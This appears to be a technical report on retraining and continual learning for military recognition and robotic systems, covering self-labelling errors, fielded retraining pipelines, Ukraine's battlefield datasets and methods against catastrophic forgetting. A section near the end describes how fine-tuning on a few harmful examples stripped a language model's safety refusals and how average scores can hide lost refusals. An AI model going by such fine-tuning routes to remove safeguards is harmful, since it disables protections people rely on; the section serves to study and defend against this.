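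Errors can grow when a model is retrained on its own labels. Let p be the model's estimate of the probability that an object is a mine. A common training method calculates a penalty of −ln(p) if the label is "mine" and −ln(1 − p) if it is "harmless", then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the penalty. Suppose a mine covered in marine growth scores p = 0.3. If a person recognised it and labelled it a mine, the penalty would be 1.20 and training would push p up. The software labels anything below 0.5 harmless, so with its label the penalty is only 0.36 and training pushes p down. If p falls to 0.1, the penalty shrinks to 0.11.

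The update made the model more certain without giving it any new information about the object, though the change looks like progress on the engineer's chart. Before the update, an operator willing to accept more false alarms could have found the mine by lowering the threshold to 0.25, but that setting now misses it.

Teams often keep only the labels the model is very confident about. This removes many borderline errors, but it keeps the confident errors and discards the unusual-looking objects that the model most needs to learn. Self-labelling is much safer when the label comes from information the model did not have when it first classified the object. For example, a drone might record a smudge at a kilometre and, half a minute later, a clear image of a truck. If the software tracked the object throughout, it can apply the later label to the earlier images. The off-road vehicle in SALON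 similarly labelled the ground by how much the vehicle shook. With either method, the team needs a test set that people labelled without seeing the model's answers.

### What reported pipelines have achieved

Chen and colleagues at General Atomics, the American company that makes the Reaper drone, give the fullest public account of such a cycle. They describe a pipeline that they say is in use with a fielded recognition model. An aircraft's sensors feed the model, which draws boxes around objects at sea for an operator. The system records these detections and any wrong classifications and sends them back to the developers. In the paper's summary, Chen and colleagues claim that automation cut the time to run the pipeline by 75% and raised accuracy by 10%.

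The 75% reduction is a much smaller achievement than it sounds because it covers only the user's physical actions, not a full retraining cycle. Chen and colleagues listed the actions of an experienced user, such as moving a mouse or typing a command, and added up standard estimates of how long each takes. The total fell from 222.3 seconds in the old process to 54.0 in the new one. The largest single item in the old process was typing out the model's deployment settings, at 75 seconds. They left out the return of data from the field, the labelling, the user's thinking and the computer's training time, on the grounds that these are the same in both processes.

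The new process therefore saves a developer 168 seconds of work per run, or about 0.02% of a ten-day cycle. The saving grows when developers try many variants, because the old process made them repeat most of the steps each time. By the paper's formula, five experiments would take about 11 minutes of manual work under the old process, but only a few extra lines of typing under the new one. Chen and colleagues also say that manual processes often take months or years and that theirs lets a model learn from the battlefield in weeks or days. That would be a far more important gain, but they give no measurements for it.

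The accuracy figure is hard to interpret too. Between October 2022 and May 2023, accuracy rose by about 10.6% while the training set grew by about 11%. The chart shows only percentage increases, so it is unclear how accurate the model was at the start. No comparison group received the same data through the old process. The team believes it could not have kept up with the incoming data without automation, which is plausible, but the extra data may explain most of the improvement.

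The pipeline also improves record-keeping, a less striking benefit that may matter more. It saves over 40 measurements and settings for each model, up from 15, and keeps them in one place instead of in individual users' folders. When a model makes a mistake at sea, developers can trace which data and settings produced it. The feedback problem remains, because operators can easily report a fishing boat that the model boxed as a warship, but can only report a boat the model missed if they notice it themselves.

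The US Navy's Project AMMO applies the same kind of cycle to underwater mine hunting. Faster training does little to shorten the time needed to recover the vehicle or validate the new recognition model, so a meaningful update time would run from the recovery of one vehicle to the launch of the next with a better model.

Striveworks announced in April 2026 that it had demonstrated retraining for the Navy on several vessels at once. According to the company, its Chariot platform took in new operational data continuously and delivered retrained models in hours. It also moved models quickly between vessels and sensors in various sea states. The models identified and tracked targets and used a single camera to estimate their distance.

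This is a vendor's press release about a demonstration. It quotes the company's chief executive but no Navy official, gives no accuracy figures from before or after an update, and is unclear about which steps the hours cover. Striveworks says that its software saves bandwidth by delivering processed results instead of raw data. If only the results leave the vessel, nobody ashore can label the objects that the model missed unless the vessel also keeps recordings for later, so any buyer has reason to ask whether it does.

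### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine has the largest publicly described collection of combat data for training military AI. Its defence ministry runs Avengers Labs, a platform developed by the team behind the DELTA battlefield system. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* puts the dataset at 5 million annotated frames, most of them from DELTA, and says new data are continuously added. The frames show tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and aircraft, including Shahed attack drones.

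The ministry's own figure of 5 million frames is safer to use than the 5 million videos described in some press reports, which would be a far larger collection. At 30 frames a second, 5 million frames would last about 46 hours, although they presumably come from many separate clips. Much of their value comes from the labels. Labelling them at ten seconds a frame would take nearly 14,000 hours, or a year's work for about eight people.

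By contrast, *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that a separate dataset for NATO and Ukrainian users gained more than 500,000 hours of drone footage in June 2026. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) names Enabled Intelligence as the company behind it. Hours of footage and annotated frames are different measures, and the number of hours does not show how much footage is ready for training.

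A second Ukrainian platform, Brave1 Dataroom, runs on software from the American company Palantir. It began with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, for developing drones that intercept other drones, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. More than 100 Ukrainian companies now train models there, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

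On 25 September 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner whose companies could use Avengers Labs. LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026) reports that the British defence ministry will choose up to 12 firms by competition, and that each must then pass Ukrainian export controls. The first competition is for models that help drones work with poor links to their operators or to satellite navigation. The firms train their models inside a secure computing environment and can't download the data. The arrangement is based on the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* of August 2026, which creates no legal obligations. Singsit's *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access* (2026) reports that in November Denmark signed a letter of intent covering similar access.

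Ukraine doesn't charge companies for the data. In return, they must license the software they develop with it to the Ukrainian armed forces, according to a New York Times report summarised in Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026). Companies can choose categories such as tanks in winter or trucks at night, but they don't watch the videos. This protects the data but makes mistakes harder to find. If a model keeps missing trucks at night, its developer can't check the videos for wrong labels.

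The data are also dated, because Ukraine delays their release to protect its troops, LB.ua reports. This lengthens the retraining cycle. The data also come from only one war, and Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the New York Times that they may be less useful in conflicts with different weapons and equipment. A British firm that trained a model on them would then face the same kind of distribution shift as when a mine recogniser is used on a new seabed.

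The ministry says a detection system trained on the dataset processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month in DELTA and finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time. It does not explain how it counted the targets the system missed. If the total came from people watching the same video, it leaves out any target that both they and the software missed, and the true rate is below 70%. One company told the New York Times that fewer than 5% of its model's detections were false, but that figure comes from training and does not measure missed targets.

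Public accounts show that models trained on this data reach the battlefield. Besides the system in DELTA, three products that companies developed on Avengers Labs were in combat use by September, according to LB.ua. Since DELTA also supplies most of the new footage, Ukraine has all the parts of a retraining cycle. But none of these accounts describes developers taking a model that units were already using, retraining it on later footage, comparing it with the old version and sending it back. This may well be happening, since developers have good reason to do it. On the evidence so far, the British and Danish arrangements are for sharing data to develop new models.

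The footage also shows people, and companies receive it in anonymised form. Livingstone and LB.ua both present the anonymisation and the delay as protection for military personnel, but neither explains what protection, if any, applies to the Russian soldiers and nearby civilians who were filmed. None of these people agreed to be used as training examples, and some of the videos show strikes. Human-rights advocates also worry about what the models will do. According to Slovo i Dilo, the licence agreements contain no separate human-rights provisions, and Ukraine regards compliance with the Geneva Conventions as the responsibility of the governments that receive access.

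Labels can also turn this into a technical fault. A recording of a strike shows that somebody attacked a person, but it doesn't prove that the person was a lawful target. If annotators label every figure near a trench as infantry, including a man who is wounded or trying to surrender, the model will learn to mark such people as targets. The companies never see the footage, so they would have no way to notice the error.

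## Updating a neural network without erasing earlier skills

Catastrophic forgetting can happen whether a network trains at a central facility or on a vehicle. A facility that has kept all its old data can mostly avoid this by training on old and new examples together. But a vehicle has little room for old data, and a facility may have deleted its old data or lost permission to use it. Researchers have developed four main types of method for these cases: penalising changes to important weights, replaying old examples, giving new tasks their own modules, and training the new network to match the old one's answers.

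### Why training on new data overwrites old ability

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the software calculates the gradient, g_new, which is the direction in weight space that increases the error on the new data fastest, and moves the weights a small distance η the other way:

θ ← θ − η g_new.

A gradient step on the new task changes the error on the old data by about −η (g_old · g_new), where η is the learning rate and g_old and g_new are the gradients for the old and new tasks. The step helps both tasks if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, but it raises the old error if they oppose each other, because the product is then negative.

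Just after the network learns the old task, g_old is close to zero because training has already reduced the error on that task about as far as it can. The first few steps on new data therefore do almost no damage to old skills. The damage then grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights have moved, and nothing in the new data pushes them back.

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) analyses the extreme case, in which a language model trains on new text until it stops improving. In the paper's simplified model, the final result depends only on the new text, whatever the network knew at the start. A previously trained network also learns the new facts faster than an untrained one, and loses the old facts as it does so.

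### Penalising changes to important weights

Many different settings of a large network's weights perform equally well on a task. There may therefore be a good solution to the new task close to the old one, if training can be made to look for it there. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which attaches each weight to its old value with a kind of spring. The spring is stiff for weights that the old task depends on and loose for the rest. Training minimises

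L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²,

where L_new is the error on the new task, θ_i* is the old value of weight i, F_i is its importance and λ sets how much the old task matters overall. To estimate F_i, the software runs old examples through the network and measures how strongly the probability of the answers responds to small changes in that weight.

Take a network with only two weights. The old task's best setting is (0, 0), with importances F = (10, 0.1), and λ = 1. The new task's error is half the squared distance from (1, 1). The penalised loss is then

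L = ½[(θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)²] + ½[10θ₁² + 0.1θ₂²].

Setting the slope to zero for each weight gives θ₁ = 1/11 and θ₂ = 1/1.1, or about (0.09, 0.91). The important weight hardly moves, while the unimportant one goes most of the way.

| Training method | Final weights | Old-task loss | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 |
| New data only | (1, 1) | 5.05 | 0 |
| Same penalty on both weights (F = 5.05 each) | (0.17, 0.17) | 0.14 | 0.70 |
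| EWC, λ = 1 | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.083 | 0.42 |
| EWC, λ = 0.1 | (0.50, 0.99) | 1.30 | 0.13 |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does better than the uniform penalty on both tasks because it restricts only the weights that the old task depends on. It still does not learn the new task fully. An engineer can lower the penalty strength, λ, so that the network learns more of the new task, but it will then lose some of its old ability. On a real system, the engineer can't measure that loss without testing on old examples.

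This example makes EWC look more accurate than it usually is, because the penalty here exactly equals the old task's loss. In a real network, the penalty only approximates that loss near the old solution, and it treats each weight separately. If the old loss were instead 5(θ₁ + θ₂)², which depends on the sum of the weights, each weight would have an importance of 10 and EWC would settle at (0.09, 0.09). It would estimate the damage at 0.083, half the true figure of 0.165. With a thousand weights shifting together in this way, the estimate would be a thousand times too low.

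Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related weakness in their own experiments. They added random noise to a game-playing network, making only changes that their importance estimate rated as having no effect. The network's score should have held steady, but it fell about as much as when they let the noise change weights rated as having some importance. They concluded that the method too readily treats certain weights as unimportant.

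Their main results were still encouraging for 2016. A network trained with the EWC penalty learned a series of tasks made from scrambled pictures of handwritten digits and kept its accuracy on the earlier ones. On ten Atari video games, where human-level play on all ten would score 10, ordinary training never scored above 1. The network with EWC learned several games, although it did worse than ten separate networks. It also had a buffer of recent play and a few reserved weights for each game, so the penalty alone does not account for the result. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

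Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores two extra numbers for every weight, its old value and its estimated importance. A network of 100 million four-byte weights occupies 400 megabytes, and EWC adds another 800 during training. The extra computation is modest, since estimating importance takes time proportional to the number of weights and examples. Base personnel can run this estimate before launch and load the result onto the vehicle.

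Consolidation becomes difficult when a disconnected vehicle has to do it for something it learned by itself. The vehicle must determine when one task has ended and another has begun, but terrain usually changes gradually, as when sand gives way to rock. Each round of consolidation also increases the penalty for changing the network's weights, so after many updates the network may have little freedom left to learn. If a unit later discovers that an important weight encodes a mistake, the penalty will make the mistake harder to correct.

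### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, so the gradient g_new includes some of the old task's gradient, which restrains weight changes that would worsen performance on the old task. De Bodinat and colleagues used replay in their simulated sonar missions.

*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much old data a robot needs to retain earlier skills. A vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, learned five tasks in turn on a physical robot arm and was scored from 0 to 100 on each. With a buffer holding 0.2% of the demonstrations, scores on earlier tasks fell by about 9 points on average. They did not fall with a buffer of 2%, which for a series of 2,500 demonstrations is 50, or ten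 per task.

How often the software used the buffer mattered more than the buffer's size. When only 5% of training batches came from old demonstrations, performance on earlier tasks fell by about 21 points. If a share f of the batches is old data, the software needs 1/(1 − f) times as many batches to process the same amount of new data. Training therefore takes 25% longer if a fifth of the batches are old data, and twice as long if half are. On a battery-powered vehicle, the extra training may be a bigger obstacle than storage, since 10,000 sonar pictures of 200 kilobytes each would fill only two gigabytes.

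Replay protects only what is in the buffer. If engineers choose 50 pictures at random from a set in which one in a thousand shows a rare mine, the buffer will probably contain no pictures of the mine. Stored examples may also reveal classified sensor data to anyone who recovers a lost vehicle. Sometimes the developer is not allowed to keep the examples. A British firm that trained a model on Avengers Labs, for example, would have no original footage to replay if it later retrained the model elsewhere.

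A model that can generate data can retain earlier skills by training on its own examples of them. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small language model on four tasks in sequence, including addition and sorting digits. With ordinary training, the model lost its ability to do each earlier task. They then froze a copy of the model before each new task, had the copy generate examples of the earlier tasks, and mixed these into the new training data. This eliminated the forgetting without any stored examples.

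A recogniser can't generate images, so it would need a separate generative model, which takes up memory and has to keep learning too. SRI International, a research institute, built such a system for the strategy game StarCraft 2 in DARPA's L2M programme. According to DARPA's workshop slides, *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021), the system needed no stored data. But its score for maintaining earlier performance was −3.05, where anything below zero means a loss. A generator that rarely produces a rare object has the same gap as a poorly chosen buffer and is harder to inspect.

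### Giving new tasks their own modules

Engineers can also freeze the old weights and store the new skill in separate ones. Using a separate network for each task prevents interference, but every new task adds a full network to memory. Adapters add far fewer weights. A low-rank adapter, usually called LoRA, leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, and an adapter of rank 8 adds only 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

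If each task has its own adapter, switching off the latest one restores the earlier behaviour exactly, which makes rollback simple. A base can also send an adapter over a link that would be too slow for the full network. Training an adapter saves less computation, because the vehicle still has to run every example through the whole network and calculate how errors pass back through the frozen layers.

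The system must also choose an adapter for each input. If a sonar vehicle crosses a patch of rock within a sandy area and keeps the sand adapter switched on, it won't use the rock skill it still has. The adapters also don't share what they learn, so if one gets better at recognising a mine's shadow, the others may never improve.

A single adapter trained on one task after another can still forget earlier tasks, although people often expect it to forget less because it changes so few numbers. Its output affects every input, and new training can overwrite the adapter itself. The small add-on network that Hindel and colleagues trained for a legged robot had this problem until they added replay. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that many engineers who fine-tune language models are doing continual learning without realising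 it, and should expect forgetting even from short training runs on small datasets.

### Distilling from the old model

Distillation keeps a frozen copy of the old network and trains the new one to give similar answers. The total loss is

L = L_new + λ D(p_old, p_new),

where D is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new network's probabilities have moved from the old network's. Suppose the old recogniser gave a picture a 90% chance of being a rock and 10% of being a mine. If the new one gives the same answer, D is zero. If it is now undecided at 50% each, D is 0.37.

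Unlike EWC, distillation lets the weights change freely as long as the network's outputs stay the same. It also conveys more information than a label does, because the old network's outputs include its uncertainty. It requires running two networks on every comparison example, although a facility can calculate the old network's outputs once and store them as a few numbers with each picture.

The comparison examples have to resemble the old task. A disconnected vehicle that has only pictures of rocky ground can train the new network to match the old one there, but this is little evidence of how either behaves on sand. Matching the old answers also preserves the old mistakes. If the previous recogniser classified overgrown mines as harmless, distillation will train the new one to do the same unless correct labels outweigh the old answers.

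Marek and colleagues combined distillation with generated examples in a model that people use, the one-billion-weight Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained it to write Verilog, a language for designing chips, and tested it on science and general knowledge. Ordinary training improved its Verilog but damaged its general knowledge. A KL penalty almost entirely prevented the damage, whether it was applied to text the model had generated or to another model's public training data. Training on that public data without the KL penalty caused more forgetting than using no replay, because the network had to learn the unfamiliar text as well as Verilog.

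### Whether simple replay and adapters still compete

In robot tests, replay has beaten the alternatives by a wide margin. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compared replay with EWC and with plain sequential training on simulated handling tasks. The table shows those results beside the results of Zhu and colleagues' tests on physical robot arms, which did not include EWC.

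| Test | Sequential training | EWC | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm, Pi0 model | 70 points lost | 61 lost | 0.7 gained |
| Simulated arm, GR00T model | 75 lost | 77 lost | 0.4 lost |
| Physical single arm, π0.5 model | 81 lost | – | 1.5 gained |
| Physical pair of arms, π0.5 model | 69 lost | – | 1.9 gained |

The figures are average changes in performance on earlier tasks. The simulated tests measure success rates and the physical tests measure partial progress, so the rows are not directly comparable, but the result within each row is clear. In the simulations, EWC was barely better than no protection.

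The simulated tests used a generous buffer of about 20% of the data. With 2%, the large pretrained models lost roughly 10 to 20 points, much less than the 40 to 50 that smaller networks lost, although the paper's summary emphasises an absence of forgetting. The large models could also recover a seemingly lost skill after a few steps of training on it. That would help at a facility that has the old data, but not when the loss is discovered on a vehicle at sea.

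Zhu and colleagues give three reasons to distrust simulated results. The simulated tasks resemble one another, and some were probably in the models' original training data. Researchers also often rescale the robot's movements using statistics from the entire series of tasks, but a fielded system can't know the statistics for tasks it has not yet reached.

In their headline comparison, a robot that learned the five single-arm tasks in sequence with replay averaged 97.2, while one that learned all five together with the same amount of computing averaged 82.6. Most of that gap comes from a single task on which joint training scored 33, so the result does not show that learning in sequence is generally better than keeping all the data and training on it together.

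Replay is also hard to beat on language models, partly because the alternatives scale poorly. *MSSR* (2026) notes that a penalty needs reliable importance estimates for billions of weights and that separate modules complicate deployment. *FOREVER* (2026) describes those estimates as prohibitively demanding to compute. *SuRe* (2025) reports that its replay methods consistently beat EWC and O-LoRA, which is designed to stop successive low-rank adapters from interfering with one another. On T5, an older language model, O-LoRA reached 75.4% accuracy on a standard series of tasks and 68.8% on a longer one. A later variant, N-LoRA, reached 78.8% and 72.4%.

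Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are still a competitive way to train with less computation, but they do not reliably prevent forgetting. When Marek and colleagues taught mathematics to a language model of 205 million weights, the model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary training. Robots that learn by trial and error may be an exception. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that large pretrained robot models with adapters could learn tasks in sequence this way without replay and without serious forgetting. Trial-and-error learning requires many attempts and a reliable signal of success, which a target recogniser rarely gets.

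Engineers can also combine methods. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) combines generated replay, distillation and an importance penalty, on the reasoning that the first acts on the data, the second on the network's answers and the third on its weights. For a fielded recogniser, a sensible starting point is a small, carefully chosen replay buffer that stores the old model's answers with each picture. More elaborate methods are worth using only if they outperform this one on the same data and computer.

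### When a network can no longer learn

A network that keeps its old skills must also be able to learn new ones. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on long series of image-recognition tasks and on simulated robots whose conditions kept changing (*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Nature, 2024). Networks trained with standard methods learned early tasks well but gradually got worse at learning, until they did no better than a shallow network. Many units had stopped responding to any input, so training could no longer adjust them. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a small fraction of little-used units to random values.

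Other researchers soon found less drastic remedies. Lyle and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, argued that plasticity loss has several separate causes and that fixing one is not enough. They got good results by combining layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, with weight decay, which stops weights from growing too large. Both techniques are already common in large models.

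The recent robot results show no such decline. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, learning earlier tasks made the robot better at later ones on average. But five tasks are far too few to rule out a slow decline over thousands of updates, so the 2024 finding is best read as a warning about long series of updates to one set of weights. A vehicle that updates itself every night for two years faces this risk, while a facility that retrains from the same original model each time avoids most of it.

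A small network can also fail to learn because it has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a language model of six million weights on 100 billion words or word fragments, far more than a model of that size would normally get. It could then learn Spanish only by losing English. Larger or less heavily trained models had room for both. This is a problem for military use because engineers often choose a small network and train it heavily so that it runs well on a vehicle's computer. Replay can't add capacity, so the team may have to use a larger network or accept that the vehicle will lack some skills.

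### Letting uncertainty decide when to learn

None of these methods determines when to start training. The company Teledyne worked on that problem in the L2M programme. *Adaptive Learning Through Active Neuromodulation (ALAN)* (Aguilar-Simon, Brna and colleagues, 2022) describes software that uses its own uncertainty to trigger training, an idea taken from how the chemical acetylcholine regulates learning in the brain.

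A pretrained detector finds objects in a camera image and converts each into a list of features. The learning software compares these with stored templates and checks five kinds of uncertainty: whether the detector has really found an object, how well the object fits a known category, how similar it is to anything seen before, whether it is relevant, and whether it persists from frame to frame. If uncertainty is low, the system acts on its answer and learns nothing. If it is moderate, the system slightly adjusts the best-matching template. If it is high, the system rejects its answer and creates a new template. The system keeps its old skills because each update changes only one template, so the method is partly modular.

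In one demonstration, a simulated drone had learned to recognise cars only from ground-level views, and it mistook saloons for vans from the air. It flew down until it was confident of the label, then tracked the car while climbing and learned to apply the same label to the views from higher up. In a related experiment, accuracy on a new type of vehicle rose from 0 to 42% while accuracy on the older tasks did not change. The drone also classified two fire engines as different kinds of object until a simulated operator gave them the same name.

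A system that learns only when it is unsure would not correct its confident mistakes. In another test, the software learned whether to count, avoid or ignore each object it saw. Of the objects that the drone had to avoid, it correctly chose "avoid" for 78%, answered "unknown" for 12% and wrongly chose "ignore" for the remaining 10%. The drone may also be unable to fly lower for a better look when it is over defended ground.

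Teledyne's combined system met all five of the programme's lifelong-learning thresholds in its final evaluation. Its score for maintaining earlier performance had been −17.52 at the first evaluation. In the final one, it was 0.56 when the system learned each task in one block and −0.18 when it learned the tasks in shorter, scattered sessions, which is closer to field conditions. These runs assumed that the drone had already obtained each label from a clear view, so they did not test the step that replaces the human teacher.

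The learning component needs little enough computing power to run on small platforms. Teledyne reports that the component can run 2,000 times a second on an ordinary processor, not counting the detector. In 2021 the company told DARPA's workshop that it was working on tests with its SkyRaider drone. The final report's list of uses includes industrial inspection software and a recycling sorter, but no fielded drone.

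### Losing behaviour that nobody scored

A network can also forget when to refuse a request. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, and a military planning assistant might similarly be trained to reject a target at a hospital or to ask for confirmation. These behaviours depend on the same weights as the network's other skills, so retraining can change them. If a unit's logs contain only routine requests and helpful answers, retraining on them does nothing to preserve the refusals.

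In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Training on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened refusals, but less. The models in that study are old, but Marek and colleagues still list safety behaviour among the things that fine-tuning can degrade, and results on the benchmark that Hou and colleagues cite show the same.

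An average score can hide the loss of an earlier skill. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 10 of which the assistant should refuse. Before an update, it answers 900 of the other 990 correctly and refuses all 10 that it should, scoring 91.0%. Afterwards it answers 930 correctly but refuses only 2 of the 10. Its score rises to 93.2%, so a team that looked only at the total would approve the update.

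Image recognisers have limits of this kind too. If every picture in the new training set shows a clear target, a recogniser that used to label a blurred shape "unknown" may start to label it as a target.

The methods for preventing forgetting protect these limits only if the old examples include them. EWC will assign low importance to the weights behind a refusal if nobody measured importance on requests that call for one. Generated replay can have the same gap. Marek and colleagues prompted their generator with only the start-of-text marker, and it produced text resembling the model's original training data, such as scientific titles and computer code. Replaying this text preserved general knowledge, but it would contain few refusals, and they did not test whether refusals were preserved. Engineers who want to keep a refusal therefore need to include examples of it in the replay set and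 test it separately after every update.

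## Storing new skills in memory instead of retraining the network

Engineers can also avoid overwriting old skills by leaving the network's weights unchanged and giving the system a store of past experience to retrieve from while it operates. SALON's off-road vehicle kept a simple store of terrain samples, whereas a skill library holds whole behaviours, such as how to grasp a handle. The system's behaviour changes with what it retrieves.

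Designers of such systems often cite the theory of complementary learning systems, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995 to explain how the brain learns quickly without losing old knowledge. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, records each episode immediately and gives similar episodes distinct codes so that they don't interfere. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and uses overlapping codes to capture what many experiences have in common. According to *Theta mediated dynamics of human hippocampal-neocortical learning systems in memory formation*, the theory holds that the hippocampus then teaches the cortex during offline periods such as sleep. *A model of bi-directional interactions between complementary learning systems for memory consolidation* explains that this transfer is necessary because memories in a fast-learning store fade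 quickly. The division is less clear in practice, because people can learn patterns across events within minutes, and *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* cites work suggesting that the hippocampus does some of this learning too.

### How a robot stores a new skill

Singh and colleagues based their Continual Field-Adaptive Model on this theory. Frozen networks serve as the cortex. They turn sensor data into a 3D scene, divide a task into skills and propose movements. A separate store of "capsules", each describing one small piece of skill, serves as the hippocampus. The design leaves out the transfer stage. The robot never trains its networks on what it has stored, so if it loses a capsule, it also loses whatever that capsule added.

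An operator installs the initial skills by demonstrating each task once. The software splits the demonstration into phases, such as approaching a bag and gripping it, and saves a capsule for each phase.

| Part of a capsule | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Situation key | A binary code, computed from sensor data, that determines when the capsule applies |
| Recorded movement | The path the robot followed, with the 3D positions of reference points such as the bag's handle |
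| Corrections | Adjustments to what the frozen networks perceive and to the movement they propose |
| Perception anchor | An encoding of the original scene, for use when the robot's perception is unreliable |
| Confidence | How strongly to apply the corrections |
| Persistence | How long the capsule survives without use |
| Type | Whether it corrects a mistake or extends a skill, which sets how widely it applies |
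| Description | The skill's name, the conditions before and after it, the permitted ways of fitting it to a scene, and the test of success |

To pick up a bag that has moved, the software looks for the transformation T that best carries the stored reference points A onto their present positions A′:

T* = argmin [D(TA, A′) + λΩ(T)].

D measures the remaining mismatch, Ω penalises complicated transformations, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. By default the software only shifts and rotates the movement. Suppose that in the demonstration, seen from above and measured in centimetres, the bag's handle was at (0, 0), its far end was at (10, 0), and the arm passed through (0, 20). Now the handle is at (30, 0) and the far end is at (30, 10). A quarter turn anticlockwise and a 30-centimetre shift match both points, so the arm's path now passes through (10, 0).

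Before the robot moves, it checks the new path for collisions, reach and joint limits. Afterwards it uses its own sensors to check whether the movement worked, for example by measuring contact, grip force and stability. The software sets the tolerances for these checks from the original demonstration, so nobody has to write a test for each skill.

The software saves a successful movement as a new capsule only if the scene was near the edge of what an existing capsule covers. It treats a scene as near the edge if the frozen network's confidence is below a threshold and the scene's key differs from the nearest stored key by almost as many bits as that capsule allows. Suppose a capsule covers scenes within 20 bits of its key, and the last 5 bits count as the edge. A success 17 bits away, with low confidence, produces a new capsule. A success 6 bits away only strengthens the existing capsule,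 and at 30 bits no stored skill applies and the robot learns nothing.

With these invented figures, the new capsule also covers scenes within 20 bits of its own key, so the skill now extends to scenes up to 37 bits from the demonstration. After ten such steps, the robot could be storing successes up to 170 bits from anything a person showed it. Every step relies on the same test of success, because each new capsule's test is copied from the capsule it came from. If the sensors can confirm a firm grip but not which bag the robot is holding, the robot may repeat the same mistake at every step.

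The store has a fixed size, so the software also removes capsules. Each one's persistence, κ, shrinks every cycle by a factor γ:

κ ← γκ.

Successfully using a capsule raises its κ, and the software deletes the capsule once κ falls below a minimum. If κ starts at 1, γ is 0.99 and the minimum is 0.1, an unused capsule lasts about 230 cycles. This rule favours frequently used skills, but a bomb-disposal robot may depend on a skill it uses once a year, so engineers would want to exempt some capsules from decay.

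When many similar capsules accumulate, the software merges them into one or a few. This saves space and also improved performance in a simulated test, where success fell by 2.3 to 3.0 points when Singh and colleagues switched off either kind of merging. If several capsules apply at once, the software blends their corrections so that the combined correction is never larger than the largest single one. For example, three 2-centimetre corrections to the hand's position can't add up to a 6-centimetre movement.

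### What the robot tests found

The team tested the design on a robot arm, a four-legged robot, a humanoid, a quadcopter and an off-road vehicle. They varied conditions such as viewpoint, lighting and object positions, and let the robots store their successes. Average success on individual skills, the paper's main measure of improvement, rose from 74.0% to 87.9%. The paper also reports two other measures.

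| What the team scored | Before learning | After learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual skills, averaged over five skill families | 74.0% | 87.9% | 13.9 points |
| Ten missions, each a chain of skills | 70.3% | 80.5% | 10.2 points |
| Tasks, averaged over the five robots | 65.8% | 68.0% | 2.2 points |

Singh and colleagues note that these are different units and warn against multiplying skill rates to predict mission rates. Their warning is fair, but it does not explain why the gain on whole tasks is only about a sixth of the gain on skills. A buyer cares about whole tasks, so the 2.2-point gain there may be the more useful figure. That gain still compares well with retraining by low-rank adapters, which lowered a standard robot model's average on the same five robots from 56.1% to about 50.5%.

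It is also unclear which trials the "after" figures come from. The team writes in its results captions that it scored the robots on the held-out test set after they had learned, but writes in the limitations section that it did not retest the physical robots on that set. If the scores come from the varied conditions instead, the robots may have done better partly because they had already stored successes in those same conditions. The team also says it did not measure performance on unseen conditions after learning.

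The evidence that the robots keep old skills comes only from simulation. The team trained a robot in five environments in turn and retested it on the earlier ones after each. Backward transfer, the change in performance on earlier tasks, averaged −0.5 points with capsules and −11.4 with low-rank adapters. By the fifth environment, the adapters had reached −18.2 points. The result is plausible because each capsule has its own slot, while the adapters keep changing shared weights. But the adapters were a weak baseline because they apparently had no replay, and replay nearly eliminated forgetting in Zhu and colleagues' robot tests.

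Nobody retested the physical robots on earlier tasks, so their retention is unknown. Real use could strain retention more than the five environments did, because a full store forces the software to merge or delete capsules that the robot still needs. The team did not report how full the store became, how long a write took or how often the robot stored a false success. They left measuring writes to the store during field deployments to future work.

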